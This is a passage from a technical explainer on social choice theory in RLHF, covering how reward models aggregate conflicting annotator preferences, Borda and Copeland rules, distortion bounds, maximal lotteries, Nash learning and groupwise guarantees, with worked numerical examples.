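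Borda and average utility give the same order if each person's utility for a response is the response's average plus independent noise, with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. But they can differ even when every majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. In one of the paper's examples, 60 percent of people get a utility of 10 from option X, and the rest get nothing. For option Y, 90 percent of people get 3, and the other 10 percent, who all get nothing from X, get 1. Everyone gets 2 from option Z. The averages are 6 for X, 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and majorities prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z. Yet Y has a Borda score of 0.65 and X has 0.60, because Y beats Z by 90 to 10, so the reward model ranks Y first.

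In their main experiment, the hidden context was the labeling criterion. They trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response.

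| Training data | Harmful response scores higher | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row outputs a probability distribution over ten possible scores instead of a single number. The developer then uses the score at the bottom 1 percent of that distribution, which penalizes responses on which the training data conflict. Using this low score is essential, because when the developer used the average instead, the harmful response scored higher 32.1 percent of the time, more often than with ordinary training.

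In the original dataset, the harmlessness comparisons mostly came with prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment shows how much damage hidden context can do when the prompt contains no clue to it, but not how often that happens in practice.

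### Majority labels give the Copeland rule

When several annotators judge the same pair, a developer can keep only the majority's answer and treat the minority's as noise. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. The Borda theorem still holds, but every share is now 1 or 0, so a response's score depends only on how many head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking responses by this score is the Copeland rule, which A. H. Copeland proposed in 1951.

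H wins two contests, R one and D none, so R now ranks above D instead of tying with it. A Condorcet winner always comes first under Copeland, so X would beat Y in the example above. But a majority of 51 percent counts as much as one of 99 percent. In the Pell Grant example, the order of the two replies stays the same, but the gap between their scores keeps growing until the penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it. If the reference model mentioned the grant half the time, and the weight λ on staying close to that model is 1, a model trained on the split votes would mention the grant 20 percent of the time. With majority labels, it would mention the grant less and less as the gap grew.

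Small panels give a result in between. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's answer. A reply that 55 percent of the population prefers then wins the label only 57.5 percent of the time. H's Borda score rises to 0.647, while R's is 0.428 and D's is 0.425. R is now ahead of D, as it is under Copeland, but only slightly.

### Near-copies

Borda's weakness with near-identical alternatives carries over to reward models. If we add a fourth reply, R2, that is a slightly flawed copy of the refusal, everyone ranks it just below R. The rankings are now D, H, R, R2 for 45 annotators; R, R2, H, D for 35; and H, R, R2, D for 20.

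| Reply | Borda points before | Borda points with R2 | Weighted score with R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | **120** | 185 | **0.567** |
| R | 90 | **190** | 0.550 |
| D | 90 | 135 | 0.467 |
| R2 | – | 90 | 0.383 |

R gains a point from each of the 100 annotators, because they all rank it above R2. H gains a point only from the 65 who rank it above R2, so the winner changes from H to R. This happens even though nobody has changed their mind about the original three replies and a user would hardly notice the difference between the two refusals.

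This result depends on the flaw in R2. If annotators had split evenly between R and R2, each would have 140 points and H would still win. Because the ranking doesn't allow ties, a barely visible difference becomes 100 votes.

In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved that standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust to near-copies and proposed a repair, which Halpern and colleagues describe. The repair represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the probability that a random point in that space is nearer to it than to any other response, so responses in a crowded region share that region's weight. The developer then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses.

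Suppose D and H each have a weight of 1/3, and R and R2 split the remaining third equally. H then has the highest Borda score again, as the last column of the table shows. In these scores, each rival counts in proportion to its weight, and a response ties with itself.

This example falls outside their guarantee. They prove that adding a near-copy barely changes the other scores, and that the copy's score is close to the original's, but only if the shares P(x, y) change gradually as responses change. This condition requires nearly identical responses to be nearly tied. Here everyone prefers R to R2, so the two refusals get quite different scores, 0.550 and 0.383.

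The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. A reply that gives a safe dose and one that gives ten times that dose may differ by one character, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies. A bizarre reply far from all the others would also get a large weight, because it is the nearest reply to a large and mostly empty region.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

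If a reward model can set each response's score independently, it will give x a higher score than y whenever every annotator ranks x above y, because x gets at least one more Borda point than y from each annotator. But a real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't set each response's score independently.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, using their own weights. They proved that Bradley–Terry training can score response x below response y even when every annotator prefers x, and that the same can happen with a wide range of other convex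 loss functions.

The construction uses two features, which we can call length and warmth. Suppose that 75 annotators value both equally, and 25 dislike length and don't care about warmth. Replies A, B and C differ substantially, and each has a near-copy that is slightly shorter and slightly warmer. The copy of C is called C2.

| Reply | Length | Warmth | Utility for the 75 | Utility for the 25 | Learned score |
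|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

All 100 annotators prefer C2 to C. For 75 of them, the added warmth outweighs the lost length, and the other 25 are glad that it is shorter. Yet the reward model scores C2 lower because its best weights are about 0.71 for length and only 0.09 for warmth.

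The low weight on warmth comes from the three large comparisons. The 75 annotators rank A, B, C and the other 25 rank the reverse, so the best free scores for these three replies are evenly spaced. A and B differ only by one unit of length, so length alone accounts for the gap between them. B and C also differ by one unit of length, so their equal gap can be fitted without any weight on warmth. The unanimous comparisons between each reply and its copy raise the weight on warmth a little, but the differences are so small that getting one of these comparisons wrong instead of right adds only about 0.005 to the loss per annotator.

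Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. If annotators agreed about everything, the weights could grow until the scores matched every comparison. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between its scores increases the loss whichever response it favors, which keeps the weights small. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, therefore have the most influence on how training uses the budget.

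Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. To fix this, they propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, where Pareto optimality means respecting unanimous preferences. The rule fills the collective ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining responses that some set of weights could put there, given the positions already filled and all the unanimous preferences, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the example, this produces the ranking of the 75, with every copy just above its original.

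The rule never reverses a unanimous preference, and if the majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, it returns that ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out two practical problems. The number of linear programs the rule may have to solve grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, which guarantees that some set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences. Without such weights, it can't fill even the first position.

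### More flexible models or better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward model is not enough if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. For polynomials, they place the responses so that a simple linear formula, and no other polynomial of that degree, gives the best possible scores. They then add a near-copy of one response. Every annotator prefers the copy to the original, but the formula gives the copy a lower score.

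These theorems fix the model first and then construct responses that defeat it. The construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, it needs 27 responses at width 2 and about 1.5 billion at width 1,000. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but based on these numbers, a developer with a large network has little reason to expect the problem in any particular dataset.

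A more flexible model can tell more responses apart, so it is less likely to miss a unanimous preference. But Dong and colleagues found that majority cycles are also more common with such a model.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the data. Each comparison can be pictured as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and all have the same length, a linear reward model never reverses a unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared. The only condition on the annotators is that at least two of them have different priorities. If the fitted weights did reverse a unanimous preference, some rotation would bring them closer to every annotator's own weights at once. With evenly spread arrows of equal length, this rotation would reduce the loss for every annotator, so the original weights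 could not have been the best ones.

The developer can easily make all the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before calculating the loss. In the example above, this alone moves all three copies above their originals, with best weights of about 0.4 for length and 2.2 for warmth. But the model now puts over five times as much weight on warmth as on length because of differences that a reader would barely notice. This rescaling also increases the influence of near-copies, which Procaccia and co-authors reduce, so a developer who wants both guarantees has to reconcile the two methods.

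Evenly distributed directions are harder to arrange than equal lengths, and neither condition guarantees unanimity alone. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for evenly distributed directions with a counterexample whose proof they completed with GPT-6. When both conditions hold, the model can still contradict majorities that form a consistent ranking, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51 percent of annotators have one set of weights and 49 percent another, following the majority on every pair means adopting the first set and ignoring the second, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse this. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two sets.

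### How often linear rewards fail on real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and measure how far a linear reward is from respecting unanimous and majority preferences. They add a correction, called slack, to each response's score and use a linear program to find the smallest total slack for which the scores satisfy all these preferences by a fixed margin. They drop enough majority preferences to break any cycles but keep every unanimous one.

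Slack is a useful measurement, but a new response has no slack value, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. The researchers therefore wrote a second program that also penalizes the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the required margin.

They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. With 500 of these elections and 768 features per statement, the results were:

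| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley–Terry | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

The reduction in the first row is 16.12 percentage points, or more than nine-tenths of the reversals, though Nasipuri and colleagues describe it as 16.12 percent. They counted reversals on the same rankings they used to fit the weights, so the table doesn't show how well either method would do on new statements.

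The advantage also shrinks with fewer features. With 150 features, the second program reversed 23.5 percent of all preferences and Bradley–Terry reversed 25.7 percent. Bradley–Terry reversed fewer of the unanimous preferences than the second program did with 150, 200, 250 and 500 features. At 500, the rates were 3.3 percent for Bradley–Terry and 5.1 percent for the second program.

The 2.24 percent figure may be the most useful for judging ordinary training. It suggests that the failure Ge and colleagues discovered occurs outside constructed examples, but not often when there are many features. In a smaller test with 100 elections, Bradley–Terry reversed 14.9 percent of unanimous preferences with 25 features and 5.7 percent with 100 features.

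### Do the theorems apply to networks that learn their features?

The results above on failures of unanimity all assume that the features stay fixed during training, as they do when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a new final layer on top of it. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features too, and describe the linear model as a convenient special case. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture but have not proved that their negative results extend to deeper networks over frozen features and to transformers of a fixed size.

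A network that adjusts its features can avoid the linear model's problem. In the example with length and warmth, it could learn a feature that separates C2 from C without changing the scores of A and B. If it can give the training responses any combination of scores, the Borda theorem applies to them again, including its guarantee of unanimity. A linear model with enough fixed features can do this too. Nasipuri and colleagues show that, unless the features have some special structure, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, where d is the number of features. Nine responses to a single prompt are well within that limit, but the same weights must score the responses to every prompt, so a dataset with hundreds of thousands of responses far exceeds it.

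A reward model mostly has to score responses outside its training data. The Borda theorem does not cover those responses, and the guarantee for evenly spread comparisons covers only linear rewards. A developer could have several annotators compare new responses and count how often a fully trained reward model reverses a preference they all share. The Habermas Machine figures come close to such a test, but they use fixed features from a general-purpose text model instead of a fully trained reward model, and they use the same rankings for fitting and testing.

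## How far can a model trained on comparisons fall short of what its users want?

A reward model affects users only through the responses the trained policy gives them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore apply distortion to the policy. They ask how much average utility users can lose because the developer trains on comparisons without observing utilities.

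Their setup has one prompt and m responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and these utilities can differ between users in any way. Each user's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that user's own utilities, but the population's pooled comparisons usually don't follow the formula. The developer has unlimited comparisons, perhaps only one from each user, and must keep the policy's KL divergence from the reference model below a limit. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best policy within that limit to the average utility of the trained policy.

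### Why noise helps

When users rank responses without error, even the best lottery can have a distortion of order √m, because a user who barely prefers one response gives the same answer as a user who cares a great deal. With noisy comparisons, users with stronger preferences pick the better response more often. If β is 5, a user whose utilities differ by 0.02 picks it 52 percent of the time, and one whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99 percent of the time. Over many users, weak preferences mostly cancel out and strong ones do not, so the totals carry some information about strength.

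The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should. At β = 5, people already choose the response they prefer 92 percent of the time when the gap is 0.5, and doubling the gap adds only 7 percentage points. If the probability rose in a straight line with the gap, the totals would identify the response with the highest average utility.

Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by trapping the curve between two straight lines. For gaps between 0 and 1, the probability minus 1/2 lies below the curve's tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the chord that joins the curve's values at 0 and 1. At β = 5, the slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. It follows that, for any user and any two responses,

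P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 u(x) − 0.493 u(y).

Both sides can be averaged over users, because the right side is linear in the utilities. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is zero or more, so y's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times x's. For general β, this ratio is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No method can guarantee a smaller distortion for every m if each user gives one comparison. Suppose, for example, that β is 5 and that 20 percent of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost balance, and a tiny adjustment to the group sizes makes every pair split 50 to 50. The data then can't be used to identify A. With many responses, any method will almost always return one of the others, which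 have an average utility of 0.08, compared with 0.2 for A. Replacing 0.1 with smaller and smaller values raises the ratio toward 2.53.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within each user's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound in that case only for methods that assign a probability of at most 1/m to a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other.

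### RLHF without the KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF returns the response with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. The Borda winner does well against the average opponent but may lose to the best response head-to-head. The proof therefore relies on comparing each of them with the average opponent, so the ratio is squared in the bound. This gives an upper bound on distortion of 2.53², or 6.4, at β = 5, and of order β² in general. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the distortion is at least about β when β is large.

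Alipour and Goyal (2026) closed most of that gap in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* by proving that the Borda winner's distortion is at most twice the ratio above. This bound is 5.07 at β = 5 and close to β when β is large. For β below about 3.8, the older bound is still lower.

Gölz and colleagues suggest making β concrete by asking how often a user would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1.

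| How often users pick the worst response over the best | β | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

The guarantees get worse as users become more reliable, because a user who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. This isn't a reason to prefer careless annotators, since the guarantees assume unlimited data, and noisier answers mean it takes more comparisons to get close to them.

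The bounds also require that noise depends only on the utility gap and that β is the same for everyone. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about two responses, and members of each group get 0.3 more utility from the response they prefer. If β is 5 in one group and 2 in the other, the first group's favorite wins 59 percent of comparisons, although both responses have the same average utility. Training on these comparisons then favors the first group's response because its members choose more consistently, even though both groups' preferences are equally strong.

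### How a KL limit can make things much worse

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β when the comparison data are full of responses that the reference model rarely produces.

Suppose β is 5 and there are three responses. For 97.5 percent of users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. For the other 2.5 percent, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. The average utility is 0.195 for A and 0.025 for B. But B beats C 3.1 percent of the time and A beats C 3.0 percent of the time, because the few users who want B choose it almost every time. If C appears in the comparisons 500 times as often as A or B, nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from their comparisons with C, so B gets a higher reward than A.

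This does no harm if the policy can move to C, which is the best response. But suppose the reference model splits its output between A and B, and gives C so little probability that no policy within the KL limit can use C much. A limit of log 2 still lets the policy move freely between A and B. RLHF moves it to B, which gives users about an eighth of what A would. At β = 10, a version of this example has a ratio of more than 600.

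But the mismatch has to be enormous. At β = 5, B's reward is only about 0.015 higher than A's, while C's is about 3.4 higher than B's. B therefore gets over 90 percent of the output only if the reference model's probability for C is below 10^−200. If that probability is one in a billion, B gets only slightly more of the output than A.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that mismatch is the general cause of the exponential loss. Mismatch is the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. They analyzed RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer cuts off extreme reward values before training the policy. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to β times a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. If responses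 have the same distribution in the comparison data as under the reference model, distortion is at most a constant times β, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method. This largely answers a question that Gölz and colleagues had left open.

A developer satisfies this condition by drawing both responses in every comparison from the reference model, but may not satisfy it when reusing comparisons of other models' responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ. That seems right for moderate mismatches, but the theorems can't show how large the mismatch is in real training data.

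Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that in their model DPO produces the same policy as RLHF, so it falls equally short of what users want.

### When the pairs are not independent

The results above assume that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If users mostly compare some responses with particular others, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any β. Here is an example with β = 5, in which users almost always compare Y with W, Y with X, or X with Z.

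| Response | Utility for half the users | Utility for the other half | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2.16 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.84 |

Z is worthless to everyone, yet its reward is higher than W's. If the data compared Y and Z directly, Y would win so often that the fitted reward gap would be 5. But the data connect them only through X. Half the users are indifferent between Y and X, and the other half are indifferent between X and Z, so each step produces a gap of only 1.08, which puts Z 2.16 below Y. W is 3 below Y because everyone agrees about that pair. If the reference model produces W and Z equally often and almost never produces X or Y, RLHF moves the policy toward Z. As the probabilities of X and Y shrink toward zero, the ratio grows without limit.

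Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the models are not all compared with the same opponents. It is still unknown whether this has caused a worse model to rank first.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

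A method can avoid these failures by using the head-to-head results directly. The margin of x over y is the share of users who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

We can find such a lottery by imagining a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other one. Because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a mixed strategy that never loses on average, and this strategy is a maximal lottery.

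Take the direct answer (D), the hedged answer (H) and the refusal (R) from the painkiller example, but with a new population. D beats H by 60 to 40, H beats R by 70 to 30, and R beats D by 55 to 45. The margins around this cycle are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Response | Margin between the other two | Probability | Borda score |
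|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4 | 57% | 0.525 |
| H | 0.1 | 14% | **0.550** |
| R | 0.2 | 29% | 0.425 |

Against an opponent who always chooses H, the lottery breaks even on average, because D wins by 0.2 in 57 percent of draws and R loses by 0.4 in 29 percent. It also breaks even against D and against R. H's large win over R raises its Borda score, so RLHF without a KL limit would always return H, the least likely response in the maximal lottery.

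Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced, uses the same game, but each player chooses a whole policy. The payoff depends on how often users prefer that policy's responses to the other policy's. For a single prompt and no KL limit, a policy is a lottery over responses, so the result is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can't solve the game exactly for open-ended text, so they approximate the solution by training a policy against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

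With a KL limit, both players must choose policies within it. The Nash policy then wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility. By the straight-line inequality, the best policy's average utility is at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's at β = 5, so Nash learning attains the lower bound exactly. The proof uses the inequality only once and does not depend on which pairs the developer sampled or how often, as long as every pair appears. Gölz and colleagues also extend the guarantee to the usual form of training, which replaces the limit with a penalty.

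### What answering by lottery costs

A maximal lottery's guarantee holds only on average over draws, so an individual user may get a response that is useless to them. Mixing is also a weak way to represent people who want a refusal, because anyone who wants the dose can ask again. In the cycle above, a user who asks twice, with independent draws, gets two refusals only 8 percent of the time.

However, RLHF with a KL penalty also leaves the model with a mixture of responses, and randomness can be useful. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from several policies preserves a variety of views over repeated use, which may be particularly valuable in creative work. They also note that near-copies of a response can change a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

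A developer who wants one fixed answer rather than a lottery loses less than the classic theory suggests. Alipour and Goyal study complete rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills each place in turn, choosing among the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to e^(βu). The chance that x ranks above y then follows the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories, has the same upper bound on distortion as Borda, which is twice the bound for the maximal lottery. For large β, any deterministic rule that uses only who beats whom, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for the lottery.

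Noise also reverses the classic order of the rules. When utilities sum to 1 and rankings contain no errors, plurality is within a constant factor of the best deterministic rule, while Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion. Under Plackett–Luce, plurality does much worse than either:

- **Plurality** can lose a factor of about half of m or half of e^β, whichever is smaller. Suppose β is 5 and there are 100 alternatives. If 2.1 percent of voters value only W, and everyone else values the other 99 equally, W wins with 1.3 percent of first places against 1.0 percent for each rival. Any of the others would have produced 47 times as much welfare.
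- **Picking a random voter's favorite** can lose a factor close to m when β is large. This happens if everyone likes the same alternative almost as much as their own favorite, but the favorites are all different.
- **Plurality Veto**, which is optimal among deterministic rules when utilities are distances, can lose a factor of β ln(m)/6 over a broad range of β.

These rules rely on first or last places and ignore most of the ranking. This is encouraging for AI training, which already uses pairwise comparisons as standard data, but it depends on voters' errors following the assumed formula.

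### Guarantees for groups of users

A policy can have high average utility and still serve one group badly. The guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to particular groups within it, such as users over 65. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, require the same guarantee to hold for every group on a list that the developer writes in advance.

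If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately in each one. But a user who is over 65, a parent and a coffee expert belongs to three groups and still gets only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, many with hardly any data.

Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group:

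1. **Mix.** A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups they belong to.
2. **Compare.** The user compares two responses. In the active version, the algorithm draws one response from that mixture and the other uniformly from the rest.
3. **Update.** The result changes the lottery and weight of every group the user belongs to. Each lottery shifts toward responses that do well against the current mixture, and a group's weight rises if its lottery does better than the mixture.
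4. **Average.** The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

With enough data, no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats this policy head-to-head by a meaningful margin in any listed group. The straight-line inequality then gives each group the same optimal bound as before, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of users sampled from the group and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to return it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

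Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They rescaled the ratings into utilities and simulated one comparison per person, with the higher-rated coffee always winning and ties broken at random. They measured welfare on people left out of training. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

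| Method | Four coffees | Six answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning left the worst-served group of coffee drinkers worse off than a policy that ignored all the data. It raised average welfare in the population but lowered it in several groups. Most of GLHF's advantage comes from using information about which groups a user belongs to, since the same algorithm without groups does about as badly as Nash learning.

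The theorem does not explain these results, because comparisons without noise correspond to an infinite β, for which the bound is also infinite. With noisy comparisons at β = 4, the worst-group figures for coffee were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. But even at this β, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for about 3,000 comparisons. At 95 percent confidence, its formula allows a head-to-head disadvantage of about 0.85 in the whole population, out of a maximum of 1. Reducing this to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 comparisons.

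The coffee result is evidence that the algorithm can work well on modest data, but it comes from a small test. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgment, after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. They simulated real people's comparisons, and in the second test they also used synthetic ratings. The policy chose among four or six fixed options, so the tests did not involve training a language model.

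### From worst cases to deployed models

None of these works measures the distortion of a deployed chatbot. The theorems show what can happen in the worst-case population, and the populations in the proofs are artificial. Worst-case ratios of 5 for RLHF and 2.5 for Nash learning do not mean that switching methods would double users' welfare, because the two may well return the same response on an ordinary prompt. Without a KL limit, they will return the same response whenever one response wins every head-to-head vote and also has the highest Borda score.

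The theory also doesn't cover how a model generalizes from some prompts to others. Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can take any form within the KL limit. A real model has to apply what it learned from a few thousand prompts to millions of others, and errors in that step could be larger or smaller than the losses described here. The guarantee of 2.34 also depends on an illustrative assumption that users choose the worst response over the best in one comparison out of a hundred.

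## Would measuring strength of preference remove the limits?

A developer who wants to know how strongly people feel could ask annotators to rate the replies instead of ranking them. This works only if the ratings measure how strongly each annotator prefers one reply to another and the developer can compare that strength across annotators.

Gambles are a standard way to measure how strongly one person prefers some replies to others. An annotator's best reply is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The annotator then says what chance of getting the best reply, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting the middle reply for certain. If the answer is 90 percent, the middle reply has a utility of 0.9, which means the annotator finds it nearly as good as the best one. But the 1 and the 0 are conventions, so these utilities don't show whether the gap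 between best and worst is a mild annoyance to the annotator or a matter of life and death.

### Measurement without comparison

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that measuring each agent's utilities does not get around Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare them across agents. Without a common scale, an agent's utilities still represent the same preferences after being multiplied by ten or increased by five, so a rule has to return the same collective ranking either way.

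Under Arrow's independence condition, restated for utilities, the collective order of D and H can depend only on the agents' utilities for D and H. For any agent who prefers D to H, multiplying those two utilities by some positive number and adding some constant turns them into 1 and 0. The rule must therefore treat an agent with utilities of 10 and 9 the same as an agent with utilities of 10 and 0. It can then use only which of the two each agent prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

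The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of comparison across people that make reasonable rules possible:

- **Gains and losses.** If we can tell whether one person gains more from a change than another loses, we can use the utilitarian sum. Each person's zero point can stay arbitrary, because moving it adds the same amount to every alternative.
- **Levels.** If we can tell who is worse off, we can use maximin, which picks the alternative whose worst-off person is best off. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

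Both rules satisfy Arrow's five conditions, restated for utilities.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only gains and losses can be compared between people, adding up utilities is the only rule that judges alternatives by people's utilities alone, treats people alike and prefers any change that benefits everyone. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) contains a stronger version with a simple proof. Suppose two people have utilities of 5 and 1 under x, and 2 and 4 under y. Since the rule treats people alike, we can swap the utilities under y to 4 and 2. Since only gains and losses are comparable, we can also subtract 4 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's. This leaves 1 and 0 under x, and 0 and 1 under y, which are equally good because they differ only in who gets what. So alternatives with equal totals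 are equally good.

Anyone who thinks that levels are comparable can reject the subtraction step, because it discards the information about who is worse off. If both levels and gains are comparable, both rules are available, and they can give very different results. In the invented case where the annotators who want D care most, D has by far the highest total welfare. Leximin still picks H, because 55 people have a utility of only 1 under D, compared with 45 under H. This disagreement is about ethics, so more measurement can't settle it.

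### The scale can pick the winner

A common shortcut is to put everyone's utilities on the same scale with a fixed formula. Suppose the 100 annotators have the utilities below, with each person's best reply at 1 and worst at 0. The last two rows show the totals, first for these utilities and then after rescaling them so that each person's utilities sum to 1.

| | D | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 annotators | 1 | 0 | 0 |
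| 35 annotators | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 20 annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Welfare, best reply at 1 and worst at 0 | 45 | 51.5 | **53** |
| Welfare, utilities sum to 1 | **45** | 27.1 | 27.9 |

R wins on the first scale and D on the second. The second scale makes each annotator's utilities sum to 1. The 45 annotators who like only one reply give it their full point, while the other 55 like two replies and have to split the point between them, which divides their utilities by 1.9. D beats R if the step from worst to best counts for at least 18 percent more for the 45 than for everyone else, and the annotators' answers don't show whether it should.

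Both formulas also violate independence, because a person's scale depends on which replies are available. Suppose there is a fourth reply that the 45 find as useless as H and R, and that the other 55 find as far below D as D is below their favorite. Adding it raises D's utility for those 55 from 0 to 0.5 on the scale from worst to best. D's welfare becomes 72.5 and R's becomes 54, so a reply that nobody wants changes the winner from R to D.

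Blackorby and colleagues suggest better anchors, which don't depend on the options. They set a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1, and prove that this makes measured utilities fully comparable. A developer could anchor ratings similarly, for instance with "no better than getting no reply" and "solved my problem completely". The comparability comes from deciding to treat the distance between the two anchors as equal for everyone.

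How easy that decision is to defend depends on what utility means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are hardest to justify if utility means felt pleasure, which only the person feeling it can experience. Satisfaction of desires is easier to compare, for example by matching people's best and worst outcomes, but it is unclear how to treat people who have expensive tastes or have learned to want little. Resources or abilities are easier still to compare. For the painkiller question, a developer could count overdoses instead of satisfied annotators, but that would replace the annotators' preferences with another objective.

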